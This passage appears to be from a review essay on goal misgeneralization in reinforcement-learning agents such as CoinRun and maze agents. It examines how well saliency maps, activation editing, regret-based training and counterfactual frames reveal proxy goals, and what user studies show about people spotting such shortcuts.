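These measurements cannot be assumed to apply to the 2020 network, because Langosco and colleagues tested their own agents, which had a different design, trained for a tenth as long and never saw the velocity squares. The 2020 critic may have relied on the coin more than theirs did. When the 2020 team reduced their display to the four features that most influenced the value estimate, one was the coin and none was the wall, although their wider search had found a feature for long walls. This critic once mistook a background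 shape for a coin, but the shape was next to a wall, so the error does not indicate how the critic would value a coin in the open.

### An actor that goes through the wall

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to check whether the agent would stay there, as might be expected if the critic valued the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it kept going right and passed through. In a typical run, the value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall and fell afterwards, but the agent did not come back.

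The actor and the critic had therefore generalized differently. The critic assigned higher value to being at the wall, while the actor just moved right. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because moving right was a proxy for reaching the wall, which was itself a proxy for reaching the coin.

This is less surprising given how PPO works. The critic influences the actor only during training, and in training each level ended as soon as the agent touched the coin by the wall. The agent could never go too far right, so it was never corrected for it. A critic that values the wall can therefore train an actor to go right without training it to stop.

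A perfect critic would not have prevented the problem either. Even if its estimates had depended only on the coin, going right would still have been the correct behavior in every training level. Langosco and colleagues also note that differences between the actor and the critic could cause goal misgeneralization even when the critic has learned the true value function.

In this experiment, even a correct explanation of the critic could have misled a reader about the agent's behavior. Suppose a map had correctly shown that the value estimate depended on the end wall and not on the coin. A reader who used it to predict that the agent would stop at the wall would have been wrong in all 114 cases.

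The agent may prefer a direction because that goal is simple. Koch and colleagues suggest that training favours proxy goals that are simpler than the intended one or easier to predict from the observation. Moving right does not require recognising objects, and it still guides the agent during the long stretch of a level when the coin is out of view. This is a hypothesis that they did not test in CoinRun, for example by making the coin larger or keeping it in view.

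### Looking for the coin inside the actor

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried to get an agent to recognize unfamiliar situations and ask an expert for help. They trained a PPO agent on ordinary CoinRun and ran it on 1,000 levels with moved coins, where it could hand control to a second agent trained on such levels.

In one version, the agent asked for help whenever its action probabilities were unusually uncertain. It seldom asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was what had changed from training. It mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent might by then have detected that there was no coin. A simpler possibility is that standing at the wall was unfamiliar, because in training the level had always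 ended by that point.

They then trained two helper policies on the moved-coin levels to choose, at each step, whether the original agent or the expert should act. One helper took the game image as input, while the other took only the activity of the original agent's second-to-last layer, which the agent uses to compute its actions. The table shows how often each helper gave control to the expert.

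| Helper's input | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Original agent's activity | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper that received the image called the expert when a coin appeared. The other helper tended to call the expert near ledges, and its choices did not seem to depend on where the coin was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

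This goes further than the experiment allows. Many coins in these levels were on ledges, so the helper could do very well by calling the expert near ledges, without extracting a faint coin signal even if there was one. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to tell from the same activity whether a coin is in view. The result also concerns only a late layer. A network can detect coins in an early layer, as the 2020 network did in its third, and discard the information before it chooses an action. Still, the experiment fits the other evidence, and any information these agents have about the coin seems to have little effect on the actor's decisions.

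### Why the first explanation misled

The 2020 explanation described the critic. Its method works for any output of the network, including the scores for individual actions, but "good news" and "bad news" referred to the value estimate. Readers could easily infer "the agent wants the coin" from "the coin raises the agent's estimate of success", but the permeable wall shows that this inference is unreliable even when the account of the critic is right.

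An attribution map of the actor would have been more relevant, but it might not have shown whether the agent was pursuing the coin, because the frames would still have come from ordinary levels, where the coin is at the end. If the map had highlighted the coin, the agent could have been using it as a sign that the end was near. A map that didn't highlight the coin would have been a clue that the agent was ignoring it, but an easy one to miss. Nor could a map show a general tendency to move right, as in a policy that always does so, because that tendency isn't located in any part of the image.

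The explanation of the critic also had a weakness, because coins and long walls always appeared together. Hilton and colleagues pointed this out themselves, but they did not ask what the agent would do if one appeared without the other.

The explanation seems to have been mostly true of the levels it came from. The 2020 network did have a feature that responded strongly to coins in those levels, and the team's editing experiments show that at least some of the features affected the agent's behavior. The further inference that an agent will go and get the coin if its critic assigns the coin a high value was wrong, but the 2020 team had not claimed this.

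The label "coin" is harder to defend. It implies that the feature detects coins in general, but the frames could support only a narrower label, such as "coin at the end of a level". The reanalysis is weak evidence that the narrower label was correct. A good way to find out would be to keep the original features fixed and move the coin in the original version of the game, as Hilton suggested. It would also help to remove the coin feature from the network, as the team did with the buzzsaw feature, and count how many moved coins the agent still collects.

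Armstrong and colleagues did separate the two goals, using their company's algorithm, ACE. It needed images from the first 50 steps of 50 moved-coin levels, without reward labels, to compare with rewarded and unrewarded images from ordinary levels. ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could look at a typical image for each and pick the intended one. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7 percent of levels, compared with 59.1 percent for the ordinary agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards, without anyone choosing, got it in 65.4 percent.

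ACE is proprietary, so outsiders cannot examine how it generates its candidates. It also identifies which goals fit the data, but not which of them a given agent has learned. Still, the person in this procedure has a much easier task than the reader of a heat map, because the two possible goals appear side by side. Unlabelled images from moved-coin levels made this comparison possible, and nothing similar was available for the 2020 explanation.

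### A few misplaced coins in training

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the time, and tested them with the coin always in a random place. Even the agents trained at 2 percent reached the end without the coin about a third as often as those trained at 0 percent, and higher percentages reduced this failure further.

So small a share has very little effect on the training score. An agent that runs right and collects 59 percent of randomly placed coins, as the one tested by Armstrong and colleagues did, would miss the other 41 percent. If 2 percent of levels have a random coin, its overall success rate falls by

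$$0.02\times0.41\approx0.008,$$

or less than one percentage point. Nobody would notice a shortcut from a difference that small. The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues allows for a policy that keeps the proxy goal at this price, but in practice PPO mostly found a different one.

Although randomizing the coin's position helped, the agent died or got stuck in more runs as the share of randomly placed coins rose. Agents that go out of their way for a coin may meet more obstacles, or they may have begun to look for coins before becoming good at reaching them. Koch and colleagues did not test either explanation.

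Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in another way, placing it anywhere in the last fifth of every training level. Their agents then also went for coins in the rest of the level, where none had appeared in training. Separating the coin slightly from the end of the level was enough to produce this behavior.

These agents would be a good test of explanations, but neither team used them that way. An agent trained with no randomly placed coins and one trained with them in 11 percent of levels play ordinary levels similarly but pursue different goals. If the two agents' attribution maps differed on ordinary levels, the maps would contain evidence of the goal, and researchers could try to learn what to look for. If the maps looked alike, researchers could not use them to tell which goal an agent was pursuing.

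Other researchers have proposed going further and tracing the circuit, the particular connections in the network, that makes an agent run right. One suggestion is to retrain such an agent until it goes for the coin and examine the network at stages along the way. The draft *Saliency as causality* began work of this kind. Besides swapping the network's internal buzzsaw and box signals, it replaced the signal for a chasm containing an island with the signal for a plain chasm, and the agent fell into chasms much more often. It did not apply the technique to the coin.

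## Location, colour and key-collecting goals in maze agents

Researchers found the signal for the goal object in a maze agent's network, changed it, and watched where the agent went, which the CoinRun studies had not done.

In the same work as the CoinRun agents, Langosco and colleagues adapted Maze, a Procgen game in which a mouse earns a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. They trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a square region at that corner, from 1 to 16 cells wide. Agents trained with wider regions did better in fully random mazes, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because when the cheese's position varies, going to the corner is an imperfect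 way to find it even in training.

In another version, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not rely on location to find it. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem). This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow objects.

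The third game rewards the agent for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

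A saliency map from the training mazes would probably not reveal that the agent overvalues keys it doesn't need. The agent needs a key to open a chest, so a highlighted key looks sensible, and spare keys are rare in these mazes because keys are scarce.

### Saliency maps of a maze agent

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) drew saliency maps for a cheese-seeking agent from the 2022 work. When the cheese was in the bottom left, the map highlighted the mouse and a broad area in the top right, but highlighted the cheese only faintly. The agent's probability of moving right was 69 percent. In another maze, the map was bright near the cheese, but the agent headed in the opposite direction, toward the corner.

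To check whether the corner was a stop on the way to the cheese, they started the mouse in the corner. It moved down with a probability of about 51 percent and moved left, toward the cheese, with a probability of less than 10 percent, which counts against the idea.

The first map points to the right proxy goal, but there are only a handful of examples, chosen by people who already knew about the corner, and they all come from mazes with the cheese in unfamiliar places. In a training maze the cheese is in the corner, so anyone would expect the corner to be bright.

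### Finding the cheese inside the network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internals of a network that had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 region. They ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged at some square, which they call the decision square.

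The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes, so "it goes to the corner" describes this agent poorly. It does sometimes walk past the cheese to reach the corner.

Three distances predicted whether the agent would go for the cheese with 82.4 percent accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as any of these distances grew. The cheese's distance from the top-right square mattered most, since accuracy fell to 75.9 percent without it and by less than one percentage point without either of the others.

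The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is surprising, because an efficient agent's choice would depend only on the number of steps. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal. When they repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, more steps made every network less likely to go to the cheese. Straight-line distance had no effect in three networks and the opposite effect in a fourth, so the evidence for its role is weaker.

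A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. The researchers picked out by eye 11 channels that were active at the cheese's position wherever they put it. They tested these channels by copying their activations from a second maze into the first. The copy changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the second maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place.

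A stricter comparison averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position matters for the 11 chosen channels and not for the others, as it should. But about 70 percent of the effect remains when the position matches, so these channels must also carry other information. The researchers say this result is somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese.

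### Redirecting the agent

Mini and colleagues next set a single activation in one of the 11, channel 55, to +5.5. That is one number out of 32,768, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the shortest path to a target square and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of the right moves along it:

$$P=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}.$$

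In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the probability of a correct step towards the target, averaged over all target squares, was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At those rates, the chance of walking ten steps to the target without a wrong move is only about 1.3 percent for the first edit and 2.6 percent for the second. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to steer to. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also detect cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

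They also edited the whole layer at once. Let $A(m,c,p)$ be its activations in maze $m$ with the cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $p$, and let $p_0$ be the mouse's starting square. The "cheese vector" is the difference that the cheese makes at the start, and the edited activations are

$$A'(m,c,p)=A(m,c,p)+\alpha\,\big[A(m,c,p_0)-A(m,\varnothing,p_0)\big].$$

With $\alpha=-1$ the agent became much less likely to turn toward the cheese. This has to happen at the starting square, because the formula there reduces to $A(m,\varnothing,p_0)$, which is what the network computes when there is no cheese. But the same vector kept working as the mouse moved, and even in a different maze if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

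The researchers derived a second vector by altering a maze so that its paths reached further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the agent to the corner, and adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. However, adding the cheese vector did not make the agent seek cheese more strongly, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it avoid the corner.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. The separate effects of the two vectors support this, although a single rule that weighs how near the cheese is against a tendency to move towards the corner would also fit the behaviour.

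I would be careful about calling the 11 channels a goal, because they seem mainly to record where the cheese is.

 

The agent ignores a planted signal in an out-of-the-way place much as it ignores real cheese there, so a later part of the network must determine whether it goes. Someone who found channel 55 in training mazes could easily have concluded that the agent always seeks cheese, as with the coin feature in CoinRun. However, the editing gives direct evidence that the signal affects the actor's choices.

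### Signals that are right only in training mazes

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a follow-up project on the same network, examined the last convolutional layer, just before the network chooses a move. It compared two mazes that differ by one wall, which changes the way to the cheese from up to right, along with rotated copies of both. Channel 121's activations summed to more than 35 when the way led up and to less than 11 otherwise, and channel 73 did the same for right.

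"This way to the cheese" is an accurate label for channel 73 when the cheese is in its training region. In those mazes, when the channel was strongly active at a decision square, the cheese was to the right and the mouse went right in 98 percent of cases. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went right 98 percent of the time, but the cheese was to the right in only 33 percent of cases, while the corner was to the right in 65 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because decision squares in the first group tend to be closer to the cheese, but the label still clearly fails outside the training region.

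Setting channel 121 to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40 to 52 percent. This confirms that the channel makes the mouse go up. It is weaker evidence that the channel causes the misgeneralization, because the mouse starts in the bottom left corner and the test put the cheese in the bottom right, so suppressing upward movement should help whatever the channel represents.

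Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, argue that attribution and probes (small classifiers trained on a network's activations) give only correlational insight. Their remedy is to build a maze agent whose layers are easier to take apart. Each channel multiplies two linear functions of an image patch $x$, and such a product always splits into two squares:

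$$(u\cdot x)(v\cdot x)=\tfrac14\big[((u+v)\cdot x)^2-((u-v)\cdot x)^2\big].$$

One pattern raises the response and the other lowers it, and researchers can read both from the weights without choosing test images. Oozeer and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether there was cheese on one particular square, then traced which patterns contributed to its output. Two of them together acted as a cheese detector. The probe alone would have shown little, because it scored above 99 percent even on the first layer, where the cheese's pixels are still almost directly available. This agent played the ordinary game, though, so the method has not yet been tested on an agent with a proxy goal. The method also requires changing the network before training, so it can't explain an existing agent.

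Editing activations does not work on every agent. In *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, researchers used directions found by linear probes to steer an agent in the survival game Craftax, but the agent did not adopt other goals. Editing the agent's weights was more successful.

### Colour, shape and the luck of the seed

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents and found a stranger explanation for the yellow gem result than the agent's apparent preference for colour over shape.

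The original test was flawed because shrinking the image to the agent's 64 by 64 pixel input made lines vanish about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. If the two happen independently, an agent with no preference that goes for whatever it can see would reach the gem in about 65 percent of mazes, and one that always takes a visible gem would do so in about 85 percent. The reported 89 percent therefore still indicates a strong preference for the gem, but an even split is the wrong baseline.

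Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, which cut training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They then trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred it.

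The reason seems to be how a screen encodes colour. Yellow is red plus green, so a network can detect a yellow line through either colour channel. Suppose its detector computes $rR+gG$, where $R$ and $G$ are the brightness of the two channels. Training on yellow fixes only the sum $r+g=1$.

| Object | Detector uses green ($g=1$) | Detector uses red ($r=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem | 1 | 1 |
| Red line | 0 | 1 |
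| Green line | 1 | 0 |

An agent that uses the green channel barely detects the red line, so it goes for the gem and appears to choose by colour. When the line is green, it looks as bright to the agent as the gem does, so shape can determine the choice and the same agent appears to choose by shape.

A heat map that averages over the colour channels can't show this, because the average gradient is $(r+g)/3=\tfrac13$ for every such agent. Langosco and colleagues averaged their CoinRun gradient maps this way, as is common. Separate maps for each channel would recover $r$ and $g$.

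The colour-channel account is incomplete. With plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference for green lines over red ones explained 56 percent of the variation in its preference for the gem over the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so shape may matter to it.

Of another 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. At that rate, a researcher who examines ten agents has about a 2 percent chance of finding one that behaves this way.

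Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained network's behaviour may not hold for a network retrained with another seed. The ambiguity in the training environment does carry over. A researcher who knows that yellow registers in two channels therefore knows what to test in the next agent, but can't predict from this how that agent will behave.

### Predicting the goal from the training

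Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, predict an agent's preferences from what it trained on, without examining the inside of its network. Their agents learned to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, and many then trained on a second object. The researchers had each of 298 agents choose between the two objects in 276 different pairs.

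They checked whether the choices of an initial 108 agents were consistent enough to summarize with a score for each object, as in chess ratings. In 90 percent of the pairs not used to fit the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did, unlike with the yellow gem, though the objects and colours were different.

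Their model describes an object by a list of features $\phi$ and gives it the value $\phi\cdot Sw$. The numbers $w$ change during training. The matrix $S$ stays fixed and determines how readily the agent comes to value each feature. Brown and Young call it a "saliency matrix", but it has nothing to do with a heat map and does not describe what the agent responds to in any image. Training on a goal $\phi^{(g)}$ until its value reaches a ceiling $1/\tau$ changes $w$ to approximately

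$$w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi^{(g)}\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^\top\phi^{(g)}\rVert^2}\,S^\top\phi^{(g)}.$$

Suppose the ceiling is 1, $w$ starts at 0, and $S$ is diagonal, with 2 for "cross" and 1 for "red" and "blue". Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 0.8 and "red" a value of 0.2. If the agent then trains on a blue cross, that object already has a value of 0.8, so only 0.2 is left to learn. The values end up at 0.96 for "cross", 0.2 for "red" and 0.04 for "blue". The agent still prefers red to blue, although its latest goal was blue. Brown and Young likewise found that values from the first stage persisted in their agents and that a shared feature kept new values from forming.

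The full model has 57 parameters for all 298 agents. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. It beat the simpler alternatives in every comparison, but a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well.

This is a prediction about changed environments, which few heat maps have provided. But fitting $S$ requires watching similar agents choose between unfamiliar objects, so researchers still have to run separating tests on some agents. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single seed. Their model predicts what a course of training tends to produce, and it would miss the one agent in 512.

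### Training that looks for separating levels

Another option is to have the training process search for levels where the proxy goal fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and what the agent gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

In minimax regret training, an adversary picks levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent learns to reduce it. An agent that heads for the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it is elsewhere, so the adversary can find levels where this proxy goal fails without anyone having to guess the goal in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this objective is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of the available levels.

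Practical versions only approximate this. One method stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them, and another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to them. In a maze where the cheese was usually in a corner, ordinary training failed unless about 10 percent of levels were separating levels, far more than the 2 percent that greatly helped in CoinRun. The regret-based methods all needed only 1 percent.

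The keys-and-chests game was harder for ACCEL. The adversary has to estimate the best possible return on each level, and it used the highest return the agent had achieved there. When chests are scarce, an agent seldom does well by chance, so its estimated regret was small and ACCEL performed worse than ordinary training. When the researchers supplied the true maximum return, ACCEL worked in all three of their games with as few as one separating level in 100,000.

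If there are no separating levels to begin with, the adversary can find some only if its edits can create them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent the misgeneralization even in this case. The method also depends on a reward that remains correct in these unusual levels, which is easy to arrange for cheese in a maze but may be much harder elsewhere.

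## Whether people notice the shortcut when shown an explanation

The researchers who examined the CoinRun and maze agents had usually designed the test themselves or already knew how the agent failed. Someone who checks an unfamiliar agent has only the explanation and their own expectations. They can miss a shortcut that the explanation shows, or raise a false alarm about an agent that doesn't use one.

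False alarms matter most when shortcuts are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 agents rely on a shortcut, and a reviewer flags 60 percent of those and 20 percent of the other 90. The reviewer flags 6 agents correctly and 18 wrongly, so three out of four warnings are mistaken. A study in which participants see two agents and choose the flawed one cannot measure this problem.

### Students and the hint pixels

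The researchers who planted hints for Atari agents saw a clear difference between the blur-based saliency maps of agents that copied the hints and those of control agents. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* also reports a survey of 31 students who had not planted the hints. The students watched videos of one hint-using agent and one control agent playing Breakout, then the same videos with saliency maps. After each pair of videos, they said which agent had the more robust strategy.

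| Answer | Plain videos | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Hint-using agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

After watching the plain videos, 67.7 percent of participants thought the hint-using agent relied mainly on the ball. After seeing the maps, 67.7 percent named the hint pixels. Some still chose the ball, because in some frames the map highlighted both.

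Those percentages correspond to 21 students who named the hint pixels and 18 who judged the control agent more robust. At least three students therefore named the pixels but did not judge the control agent more robust.

The survey is encouraging but small. The number of students who answered correctly rose by a net seven. If as few as two had switched from the correct answer to a wrong one, a standard paired test would not find the gain significant at the 5 percent level. The plain videos always came first, so some students may have improved because they saw the same play twice. All of them judged the same pair of agents, and the cue was conspicuous, since a Breakout player has no use for dots at the top of the screen. The questions were mostly multiple choice, which may also have drawn attention to the dots. The control agent's frames contained hint pixels too, but the survey results do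 not include how many students wrongly thought it used them.

### Redrawing a frame to change the action

A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that would have led to a different output. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns what to change in the application. For a game-playing agent, the explanation can be a redrawn frame. Pacman might avoid the shortest path to a pill, for example. If it takes that path in a redrawn frame with no ghost, the ghost was probably the reason for the detour.

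Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, produced such frames with an encoder $E$ and a generator $G$. The encoder compresses a frame $s$ to 16 numbers. The generator rebuilds the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities $\pi$. During training, another network tries to work out the action probabilities from the 16 numbers alone, and the encoder learns to prevent this. The generator therefore has to rely on $\pi$ for the parts of the picture that go with the choice of action. To explain a frame, a program searches near the agent's current internal activity for a point that favours a different action. It takes the action probabilities $\pi'$ from that point and draws

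$$s'=G(E(s),\pi').$$

Olson and colleagues tested these frames on a defect that was hard to notice by watching the agent play. They trained one Space Invaders agent normally and another with the part of the screen that shows its own ship covered, and the two scored almost equally well. Other defects had been too easy to spot or had made no difference. For example, an agent that could not see half the screen played only in the other half, and one that could not see the barriers learned where they were.

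Sixty people who were not machine learning experts took part, in two groups of 30. They played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which one was malfunctioning and what it could not see. They then studied 10 frames from each agent. Each frame came with an altered version and a picture highlighting the differences, and participants marked which objects they thought the agent was attending to. Finally, they saw a chart of their own answers and answered the original questions again.

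In the group that saw generated frames, the share who picked the flawed agent rose from 57 to 90 percent. None had identified the missing ship from the videos, but 60 percent did after seeing the frames. The other group saw real frames, chosen from 25 million stored frames because the agent's internal activity was similar but its action was different. In that group, the share who picked the flawed agent fell from 63 to 47 percent, though this drop could be due to chance. Only 17 percent identified the ship, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from guessing both the agent and the object. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways, such as having extra aliens, which made the relevant difference hard to see.

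This is unusually good evidence that people can notice when an influence is missing, as they would have to do with an agent that ignores the coin. The chart probably helped, because a short bar is easier to notice than something missing from many pictures. One participant had thought the malfunctioning agent could not see the barriers, because the barriers were more damaged on the ship's side, but dropped this idea after seeing the chart.

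However, the test was easier than a real inspection. Participants knew that one agent was flawed and chose from four objects it might not see. Olson and colleagues also doubled one training setting for the flawed agent's generator to make the changes in its frames easier to see, an adjustment that requires knowing which agent is flawed.

The generated frames were also poor counterfactuals. When *GANterfactual-RL* later applied the same method to the same two agents, the frames produced the intended action only 17 to 18 percent of the time, about as often as a random choice among the game's six actions would. The flawed agent's ship stayed still in all of its generated frames, so participants could succeed by noticing that, even if the frames were wrong about what would change the action.

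The method introduced in *GANterfactual-RL* ties the picture more directly to the action. It sorts frames into groups according to the action the agent chose, then trains a generator to redraw a frame from one group so that it fits another. The same technique can turn pictures of horses into zebras. A second network checks that the result looks like a real frame and belongs with the new action $a'$. Translating the frame back to the old action $a$ should restore the original, so training also keeps this difference small:

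$$\lVert s-G(G(s,a'),a)\rVert_1 .$$

The new frames produced the intended action 46 to 59 percent of the time for three Pacman agents, compared with 20 to 28 percent for the older method.

The three agents had different rewards. One earned the normal game score, in which blue ghosts are worth the most. Another earned points only for power pills, and the third earned a point for every step it survived. Participants saw five frames from each agent and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They got a point if they chose the right object and no wrong ones, and choosing the player's own character did not count against them.

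| Explanation | People | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original frames only | 30 | 0.80 |
| Older counterfactual frames | 28 | 1.18 |
| New counterfactual frames | 23 | 1.65 |

The group shown the new frames scored significantly higher than either of the other groups. But the researchers recruited 30 people for each group and then excluded anyone who never looked at the counterfactual frames, which could only remove people from the two groups that had them. Excluding seven less attentive people may have raised the average of the group shown the new frames.

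Participants with better scores were no better at choosing which agent should play on their behalf, whether the aim was to earn more points or to survive longer. That choice also requires knowing the game. In Pacman, an aggressive agent can outscore one that survives longer by eating blue ghosts, but people often assume that the agent that survives longest will score the most.

### Guessing an agent's goal

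Early tests of saliency maps were less demanding. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants judged whether object saliency maps matched a Pacman video they had just seen, explained the character's behaviour, and predicted its next move. They linked the maps to the right scenes, but people could do this equally well for an agent with the wrong goal, as long as its maps marked objects in the scene.

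In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from an explanation. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. One hundred people each answered four questions for each of four types of explanation. For each question, they saw a frame with an explanation and chose among the four goals, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

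| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent playing on from a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |

With about 400 answers per method, the result for saliency maps is indistinguishable from guessing. The most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People most often thought the goal of the agent trained to lose a life was to eat dots.

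People were also overconfident. When shown saliency maps, they felt confident or very confident about 188 answers, but only 24 percent of those answers were correct. They rated their understanding of the next-action descriptions almost as highly as their understanding of the videos, although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. Asking users whether an explanation helped is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

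False alarms need counting because people may choose one goal too often, whichever agent they see. With next-action descriptions, people correctly identified the survival agent 46.5 percent of the time, well above the rate for guessing. But they chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, including about a third of their answers about agents with other goals. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than that it is trying to die.

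The maps in the study may still have contained evidence of the goal. Each question showed only one frame, in which agents with different goals might act alike, and some participants said they found the explanations or the task confusing. But the result is evidence against relying on non-experts to work out an agent's goal from a single saliency map.

### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

Work on image classifiers shows most clearly the difference between confirming a suspected shortcut and discovering an unknown one. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the classifier might rely on spurious cues and gave the other group no warning.

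Participants saw one of three types of explanation or none. SmoothGrad is a gradient map averaged over noisy copies of the image. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a specified concept, such as a striped pattern. The third method shows the training images that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
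|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. Someone has to choose a concept before TCAV can test for it, so TCAV is better at confirming a suspicion than at raising one. The heat maps helped somewhat, as people who had not been warned rated the shortcut model a point lower than the sound one. But they still gave it a 3, a lukewarm rating that would not necessarily stop anyone from using the model. People shown the training images were equally lukewarm about both models.

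The maps help to explain these results. For X-rays without the hospital tag, gradient maps from the shortcut classifier and the sound one had a similarity of 0.37, where identical maps score 1. This difference fits Cardozo and colleagues' finding that a program could learn to tell such maps apart, but a person looking at an image without a tag cannot see that the tag is the problem. For X-rays with the tag, which could have revealed the shortcut, the similarity rose to 0.51 because the sound classifier's maps also gave the tag some weight. Viewers of these images were therefore at risk of wrongly suspecting the sound classifier of using the shortcut.

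Adebayo and colleagues advise testing a suspected cue on images that contain it and explaining the output it favours. For an agent, that means choosing frames in which the cue is visible and explaining the actor's preference for the action the cue favours, rather than the critic's value estimate.

Other parts carry over less easily. A game's timer is easier to find than a hospital tag because it is always on screen, but the tag looks out of place to anyone who knows medicine. The opponent's paddle in Pong is harder to recognize as a shortcut, since a player has good reason to watch it. Gajcin and Dusparic also point out that an agent's actions are part of a sequence and depend on its goals and plans, which explanations borrowed from image classification may leave out.

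### Choosing the frames and colours

A person can look at only a few of the thousands of frames in a game, so what they notice can depend on how those frames are chosen. HIGHLIGHTS, the method *GANterfactual-RL* used, picks moments when the agent's value estimates differ greatly between actions. If an agent ignores coins, its estimates would probably barely change when it passes one, so the summary could easily leave out that moment, even though it would be the most revealing.

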